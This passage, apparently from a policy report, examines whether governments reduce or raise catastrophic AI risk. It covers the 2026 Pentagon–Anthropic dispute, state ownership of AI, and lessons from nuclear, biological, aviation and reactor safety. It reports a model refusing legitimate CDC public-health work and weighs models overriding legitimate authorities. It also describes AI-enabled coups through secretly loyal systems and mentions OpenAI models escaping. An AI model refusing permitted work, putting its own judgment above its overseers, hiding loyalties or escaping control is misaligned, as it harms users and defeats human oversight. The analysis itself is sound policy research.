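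Much of this dispute depends on how dangerous unregulated AI is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound rule halves the chance of catastrophe and a captured one adds 5 percentage points. For someone who puts the chance at 80% without the rule, a sound rule lowers it by 40 points and a captured one raises it by 5, so they should support the rule if it has more than an 11% chance of turning out sound. For someone who starts from 10%, a sound rule lowers the chance by only 5 points, so they should support the rule only if it is more likely than not to turn out sound. Two people can therefore disagree about a rule even if they agree about how governments behave.

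Government mistakes also last longer. Karnofsky thinks governments are "stickier" than companies, meaning that they find it much harder to get rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. A company can drop a bad internal policy in an afternoon, but repealing a law takes a new majority, and by then some group may depend on it. A fixed compute threshold, for example, could become outdated. However, companies can drop good policies just as fast, and the public may want a law precisely because it is hard to undo. An expiry date or a duty to revise technical thresholds would reduce the risk of keeping outdated rules, but it would also give lobbyists a regular opportunity to weaken them.

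General pessimism about regulation can be used to oppose any bill. A commentator at LawAI, a legal research institute, is also sceptical of most AI regulation, but criticises writers who agree that catastrophic risks need targeted rules and then oppose each one that legislators propose, including New York's RAISE Act. To make a useful charge of regulatory capture, critics have to identify who would gain from a particular clause and how. Requiring an expensive licence plainly favours large companies over small ones. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal, that developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, gives large companies much less to exploit.

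### Security as a reason to take power

A government that calls AI a security threat can claim secrecy, emergency powers and control over private companies. The public then finds it harder to judge whether the threat was real or officials are using the powers for something else. This is the political version of Tabarrok's worry. An agency that restricts a model because terrorists might misuse it may want the same model for policing or propaganda.

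*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, warns that rules which centralise power in the name of "safety" could reverse the gains of the Enlightenment. It recommends publishing models openly, so that many people can help find and counter threats, and regulating high-risk applications instead of the models themselves. Openness makes it harder for a state to keep the strongest AI to itself, but also makes misuse easier. Rules on applications may miss the uses that Tabarrok fears most. The European Union's AI Act, which the essay cites with approval, exempts military and national-security systems.

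Some government powers over AI carry a much greater danger of abuse than others. A duty to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon gives officials very little to use against their opponents, while authority to take over a company's models, or to decide in secret who may use them, gives them a lot. Kokotajlo supports some regulation because he expects it to make totalitarianism less likely. Public reporting would help by making it harder for a company or a government to run a secret project.

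### Whether officials grasp the danger

All these arguments depend on officials understanding what they are dealing with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, doubted in 2025 that officials do. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on their book's website, they describe policymakers in Washington who believe that the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who believe that regulation will fix the problem. They write that everyone in power seems to imagine that somebody else will deal with it. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence.

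That description no longer fits every official. The New York legislators who urged companies to slow down together in September 2026 saw the danger. The White House restricted frontier models that summer but resisted a slowdown, which suggests that an administration can take AI's power seriously and still want more of it.

Explaining the danger to officials should help if the main obstacle is that they don't understand it. But if Tabarrok is right about their incentives, explaining how powerful AI will become may mostly persuade them to build it. He thinks the senators who heard Altman in 2023 learned only that fear of AI could serve their own pet projects. Mathers offered a counterexample from the same month as the essay. President Biden's commerce secretary had just given a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute to Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on alignment. That appointment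 is hard to explain if governments reliably put other goals first. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British institute, told Tabarrok that many capable people there took both misuse and misalignment seriously. Sourbut did not fully understand how that had happened, and it felt to him "contingent and precious".

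## Governments as owners and military users of frontier AI

A government that buys frontier AI can use its spending to press for safer models or for models with fewer limits. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic for fewer limits. When the company refused, the government tried to stop every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic. The dispute went to two courts, and their records show in unusual detail how a state bargained over what the AI it buys may do.

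### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude model in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon saw no danger in these limits at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

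In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes his memorandum, in which he judged moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

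Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

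Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that requiring surveillance to be "lawful" was too weak a test, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

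The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, was still negotiating contract language with Amodei and told him "we are very close here".

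Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and different courts hear challenges under each. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). In her final ruling, on 27 August, she concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded the procurement law. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which relied mostly on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's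 only remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government instead. On 8 April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at suppliers who might secretly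 sabotage a product, and its history as concerned with hostile states, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

Only one of the two designations is therefore still in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The outcome will affect Anthropic's reputation and other contractors more than the Pentagon's own systems, because the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by September, and even Lin's ruling did not require it to move any back.

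### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on a principle that most people accept, that elected leaders should decide how the army fights, not a software supplier. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Another worry is practical, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the limits.

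Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch. A company that refuses to sell something for one purpose leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had other possible suppliers. The principle of elected authority therefore justifies dropping Anthropic as a supplier, but not punishing it.

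In practice, elected authority also meant the executive branch alone. Congress has not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own directive. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself once a commander has decided to deploy it. The department can rewrite the directive and need only tell Congress within 30 days. Its promise to stay within the law therefore gives less assurance, because it writes much of that law itself. A letter to Congress, quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), argued that Americans should not depend on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, since that is Congress's job.

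Other companies could see what Anthropic's safeguards might cost it. The company gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said that it had secured limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But an article from the Council on Foreign Relations points out that when asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI said it could end the contract and did not expect to need to. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon agreed to roughly the same limits that Anthropic had requested, which fits Lin's finding that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its criticism.

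One dispute is enough to show that a government can put this kind of pressure on a leading developer, but not how often governments will, or whether a different administration would have walked away without applying it. The dispute's effect on catastrophic risk is indirect. The Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons, and neither of the disputed limits concerned pathogens or the loss of human control. The larger effect may be on the next company that considers refusing a government request, but nobody has measured that.

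### From contracts to ownership

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it owned Claude and could survive without the Pentagon's money. As a government moves from buying AI to owning it, fewer people can refuse the government's demands.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to build | Who can still refuse the state |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company | The company, by declining a use or the whole contract |
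| Partial control, such as security rules, a veto over releases or seats on the board | The company, within limits the state sets | The company, at the risk of penalties |
| A single consortium under state direction | The state and the companies together | Mainly senior staff, who have no competitor to join |
| Ownership | The state | Individual employees |

The United States has already moved some way down this table. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind mid-war, but it could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that Washington would add controls piece by piece like this, without buying the companies outright.

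Others have argued for a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence and that the government would have to take charge by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first.

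Such a project would reduce competition among domestic companies. In one branch of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the computing power of trailing American companies to the leader, which can then slow down and make its AI safe. This is plausible if the main pressure comes from domestic competitors. If Amodei is right about how closely China follows, a merged project might gain some months for safety work, but not years. It would also lose rival teams that check each other's claims, and it would leave the government with fewer alternative suppliers. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months only because other companies had comparable models.

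Government ownership should improve security, since a state can provide counter-intelligence, vetted staff and guarded sites. But it can provide most of that to private companies too, and a single project that holds all the best models is a more valuable target. State security can also fail, as it did when Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

Security that keeps out foreign spies also keeps out journalists, outside researchers and most legislators. When OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, the company told the public, and the employees' statement on pacing followed a week later. In a classified project, the same accident could stay secret, and an employee who described it might go to prison. Anthropic's experience suggests that secret decisions can be poorly justified. The company saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued, and the sole justification in them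 was Michael's four pages.

Rival states would probably respond faster to a government project than to a private one, because its military purpose would be obvious. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a Manhattan Project for AI partly because China would notice a vast secret site and might speed up its own work or sabotage the American effort. Supporters can answer that China already treats American companies as part of the state's effort, and that one project would be easier to halt under a treaty than several companies. Both points have some force, but the second helps only if a treaty is available.

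Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar weighed most of these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were unsure how a single project would affect racing and security, but more confident that it would concentrate power. Mainly for that reason, they thought it was probably a bad idea.

### Whether rulers would still need people to obey

Concentrated power matters more if AI also removes the people who now restrain it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and their argument runs roughly as follows:

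1. Nobody can seize or hold a state today without the cooperation of many soldiers and officials.
2. Advanced AI could do much of those people's work.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to them personally.
4. A small group could gain that control before anyone else was able to stop it.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. The leaders of a company or a government project could give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. A state project with one chain of command makes all three easier.

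Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to occupy the legislature and arrest its leaders. Today that takes thousands of people, including soldiers at the doors, drivers, jailers, technicians to cut communications and prosecutors to invent charges. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn the targets. Suppose the plan needs 20 commanders, each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to wreck it. All 20 go along about 12% of the time. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to three, all three go along about 73% of the time.

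In practice, commanders watch one another. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so refusals come in clusters. A president would also pick loyal commanders in advance. These complications can help or hurt a plotter, but one who has fewer people to persuade can still choose them more carefully and is less likely to meet a refusal that others will follow.

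The second premise is the weakest for now. No army has the machines to storm a legislature and guard prisoners without soldiers, and even an automated force would need people to repair and supply it. But a ruler who already holds power could replace informers and censors with AI much sooner. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. Much of that work was listening, reading and filing, which AI can already do. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance therefore bears on catastrophe more than it first seems to, so it is discouraging that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

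AI may give coup plotters no advantage if their opponents have similar systems, but opponents would lack such systems in a state with only one AI project or where one developer is far ahead. Another objection, which weakens the third premise, is that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably loyal to anyone. If that remains true, a would-be dictator may end up with a system that nobody controls, which would be a different catastrophe.

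### Keeping power for good

The danger depends on whether a regime can keep power as well as seize it, because dictatorships have so far come to an end. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that totalitarian regimes usually softened after a leader died and less zealous successors took over, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Contact with freer and richer countries also undermined their subjects' belief in the system. He worried that new technology could solve these regimes' succession problem and that a world government would leave its subjects no other countries to compare with their own. He guessed at a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, and 25% if a world government of any kind formed.

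Caplan had life extension and genetic screening in mind more than AI. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how advanced AI could preserve an exact record of a ruler's goals and keep pursuing them long after the ruler's death, leaving no successor to lose faith. Caplan's percentages are guesses, and the record of totalitarian states is short. His reasons for their collapse are more useful, because they show why it matters to keep several independent states and the ability to replace leaders.

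### Safeguards and their costs

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to audit those systems for secret loyalties. They also propose that governments buy from several suppliers, and that no official or company have sole access to the strongest capabilities. Some soldiers might have refused the president's order in the example if they had received it, and these measures are meant to build a comparable refusal into the machines that replace them.

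Refusals can also do harm, though. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for legitimate public-health work. Anthropic fixed the problem, but a similar mistake in battle could kill people. A general may therefore object to built-in refusals for the same reason that Hegseth objected to Anthropic's contract. A model that refuses unlawful orders must also assess which orders are lawful, and a president planning a coup will have lawyers ready to say that the orders are. If the model is built to follow its own assessment over theirs, legitimate authorities will find it harder to correct when it is wrong, which adds to the risk of losing control of it.

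Giving several agencies and companies access to the strongest models makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it also creates more places to steal the models from and more competitors in an AI race. Giving courts and legislative committees access avoids some of these risks, because they only need to inspect powerful systems, not build them.

Congress could answer the government's objection to Anthropic by writing the limits into law. Options listed by the Congressional Research Service include codifying the directive on autonomous weapons, requiring more notice of how the military uses AI, and withholding money for particular uses. Elected representatives would then set the limits, and a contractor that insisted on them would be following the law. Officials and soldiers would still have to enforce such a law against a president who broke it, so it would do the most good if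 Congress passed it while the state still depended on them.

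## How states have handled earlier dangerous technologies

Since the 1940s, governments have built nuclear weapons, paid for research that makes viruses more dangerous, and written safety rules for airlines, power reactors and genetic engineering. What they did by themselves, without treaties, gives some evidence of what they may do with AI.

### The first atomic bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945 in the secret Manhattan Project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak. No company could have paid for that, so without governments nobody would have had a bomb in the 1940s.

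In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to review the theory of the atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe did the calculation and concluded that it could not, essentially because the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it. Robert Serber, who attended the meeting, recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that ignition was a question "only for a few hours".

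Bethe was right, but very few people outside the project had a chance to check. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, mentioned the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, and it was included in a document sent to Washington. According to Serber, people there kept noticing it and sending the question back. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew by the night of the test in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that the betting at first displeased Groves. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he knew of no evidence that the scientists had raised the matter with the country's civilian leaders. Hitler did hear about a similar danger. Ord quotes Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg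 would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the physicists' written analysis doesn't yield a probability. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

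Even an invented limit shows what risk one official thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths. That is far fewer than the tens of millions killed in the war, but the estimate excludes future generations, and most of the people at risk were not American and had no say in the decision. Kent calculates that a limit consistent with ordinary radiation-safety policy would be about one in a million billion per year.

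Ord's main criticism is that secrecy prevented outside review, while the scientists who did the checking badly wanted the bomb. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently without breaking secrecy. He also describes how American scientists in 1954 expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. This shows that the best experts in a secret programme can make a large error about something they have studied for years. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the ignition analysis deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain.

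A government that starts a dangerous project because of a rival may continue after the rival stops. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. American work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, under pressure to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam that July. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that a report by project scientists who opposed using the bomb and wanted international control never reached the president.

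### Arsenals, accidents and false alarms

The American stockpile grew from a few bombs in 1945 to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to figures the Pentagon declassified in 2010. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world total at its peak, in 1986, at about 70,300. Yet the Pentagon had calculated in the 1960s that about 400 one-megaton warheads would kill some 30% of the Soviet population and destroy three quarters of Soviet industry. Planners wanted many more because they feared a surprise attack on the weapons themselves, and because each side based its arsenal on its worst-case estimate of the other.

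The number of nuclear warheads worldwide had fallen to 12,187 by early 2026. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, and it now continues only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

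Weapons kept ready for use can also go off by accident. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Both bombs were set to "safe", but the crash carried out steps that normally needed a human, and both began their arming sequence. A single low-voltage switch stopped one bomb from exploding. History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* adds that this switch was highly vulnerable, and that the impact had moved the other bomb's switch to "armed".

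Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, gave his verdict on that switch in a 1969 document that stayed secret until KVPR (2013) and other outlets reported it. In 1968, the Pentagon had set a standard that an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. The state did regulate its own weapons, but Sandia's engineers argued for years before the armed forces fitted older bombs with safer parts, according to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013).

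Handling false alarms depended more on human judgement. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a technician had put a training tape into a live system. Officers checked with radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension between the two countries also made officials sceptical. New procedures kept training tapes off the main system, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced two more alarms, and some bomber crews started their engines. According to Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the computers might give false warnings again, but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous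 computer information.

The Soviet Union also had false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false without independent confirmation. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared that year that the West would launch a first strike under cover of a NATO exercise. Across these false alarms, the safeguards that worked were a second source of information and a person willing to doubt the first. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reports growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. Doing so could make it less likely that a person will question a false warning.

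In his introduction to Serber's book, the historian Richard Rhodes argues that nuclear weapons made world war too destructive to fight. If so, they may have replaced a high risk of very bad wars with a lower risk of a much worse one. No great powers have fought an all-out war since 1945, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to the bomb.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Governments also create risk by funding civilian research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed from person to person. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did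 not die of it.

Estimates of the danger from creating new potential pandemic pathogens differ enormously. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that a year of such work in one high-security laboratory would cause 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths on average, accounting for the small chance of a pandemic. Fouchier replied that with his laboratory's precautions, an accident would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His figure depends on the precautions working as designed. Ordinary laboratories have had leaks. The flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so close to strains from the 1950s that it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

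The United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu in federal laboratories. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review instead. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rules did not say clearly enough which projects needed review. Only three projects had been reviewed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause and a new policy.

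The American rules had two weaknesses. They applied mainly to federally funded research, and the agency that funded risky projects was part of the health department that reviewed them. The years of vague rules are harder to excuse because a government can stop this kind of work by withholding a grant.

### Commercial aviation

Airlines are the best advertisement for safety regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death for passengers worldwide in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), continuing a series that Barnett began earlier:

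| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. Regulation doesn't explain all of this improvement, because engines, navigation and flight simulators also got better, and airlines lose customers and aircraft when they crash. The ground-proximity warning, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into a hillside, shows how these causes combine. An engineer at a private company invented it, and some airlines bought it voluntarily. After a crash in 1974, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made it compulsory for large airliners, so airlines that would have waited had to install it too.

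Comparisons between countries help a little in judging the effect of regulation. Airlines everywhere fly much the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found far higher risks in some poorer countries than in rich ones. National differences must explain much of that gap, but they include pilot training, airports and money as well as regulation. Regulation seems to deserve credit for a substantial part of the improvement, especially the independent accident investigations that let every airline learn from one airline's crash, but there is no reliable way to express its share as a percentage.

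Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the American aviation safety system as a partnership in which non-government bodies share safety information and the FAA provides the "teeth". The partnership can become too close. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

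The FAA also has less authority over the state's own aircraft. In January 2025 an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington and killed 67 people. Civil aircraft there must broadcast their position, but the helicopter wasn't doing so because the military had an exemption. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and that the FAA had the data but hadn't acted on it.

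### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 24.6 for coal and 2.8 for gas, according to Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Our World in Data, 2020). The nuclear figure includes deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Adding the 4,000 eventual deaths that UN agencies have projected among the people most exposed at Chernobyl would roughly double it, but it would still be hundreds of times lower than coal's.

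Regulation clearly limited the harm from at least one nuclear accident. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the reactor had the strong containment building that American regulators required, and only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building and released tens of millions of curies. After Three Mile Island, every American nuclear utility joined an industry body that inspects its members. Ferguson counts this as a success of self-regulation backed by government.

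The same strictness may have caused deaths. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing average coal power with one would prevent nearly 200 deaths annually at Ritchie's rates, though fewer if the coal plant is modern and clean. If safety rules make reactors so expensive that utilities burn coal instead, the rules cause more deaths than they prevent. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths by 2009, which suggests that a larger industry could have prevented more.

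Regulation was only one reason reactors became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987, and attributed only part of the increase to safety rules. Cheap coal and gas, high interest rates and public fear also discouraged building. The nuclear case is a warning about overregulation, but it doesn't show that nuclear power would have replaced coal if the rules alone had been lighter.

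### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium with genes from a cancer virus might infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to work out how to resume them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into binding conditions for its grants, which set four levels of laboratory security according to the estimated danger. Private companies mostly complied voluntarily.

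NIH scientists then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. These were much less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards, and by 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Nobody traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA in those years. The rules probably deserve little credit for this, since the experiments suggest that most of the work was never very dangerous. They deserve more credit for letting research continue while scientists studied the risks, and for becoming looser as the evidence came in. This shows that governments can sometimes relax rules more easily than Karnofsky feared. It helped that researchers raised the alarm, that few companies had money at stake yet, and that NIH could change its grant conditions without a new law. The organisers of Asilomar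 left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used the same techniques in a secret weapons programme.

### Why states do worse with their own weapons

States seem to have controlled civilian hazards better than weapons they wanted for themselves. The comparison is partly unfair, because bombs, unlike airliners, are meant to be dangerous. A better test is to compare how one government treated the same technology in civilian and military use, which we can do with nuclear reactors.

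The American reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for bombs. Engineers placed them about a mile apart, partly so that the others could keep running if one melted down, according to the Nuclear Museum. But in December 1949 the plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to help the air force learn to detect Soviet plutonium production. That was about 500 times as much as escaped at Three Mile Island, and no civilian operator could have obtained a licence for such a release. The people living downwind did not find out until 1986.

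Secrecy and state ownership may matter more to safety than whether a technology is a weapon. Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but the Soviet state designed, owned and regulated it. Soviet engineers learned from a 1983 test at another reactor that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power, but nobody properly warned Chernobyl's operators. State-funded virus research was also civilian, and its rules were also weak. The US Navy, however, has run reactors for decades without a reactor accident, under its own strict safety office, so a military can be careful when an accident would endanger its own ships and crews.

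The pattern has other exceptions. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, but his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Governments also tolerated coal smoke, tobacco and leaded petrol for decades, although none of these was a weapon. Regulators do best with hazards that cause frequent, visible accidents, like plane crashes, because each one provides a lesson and a reason to act. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might provide neither until it was too late. This difference may explain as much of the contrast as the state's own interest does.

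This evidence comes from a handful of famous cases, and we can't compare any of them with a world that had no governments. Survival is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 45% chance of getting through the 80 years after 1945 without one. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore only about doubles the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one. And if a catastrophe would have killed everyone, only people in worlds that escaped it could look back and estimate the risk. This bias would not apply to a war that left survivors. Near misses like Goldsboro are better evidence than our survival because they remain on record whatever followed.

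### Which kind of hazard frontier AI is

Frontier AI is both a commercial hazard and a military one. Private companies sell it to the public, as they do air travel, and its smaller failures are frequent enough for regulators to learn from. But governments also want it for their armed forces. Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and the history suggests that states will handle the first better. They may write sensible rules about what chatbots tell customers but exempt the military systems they most want.

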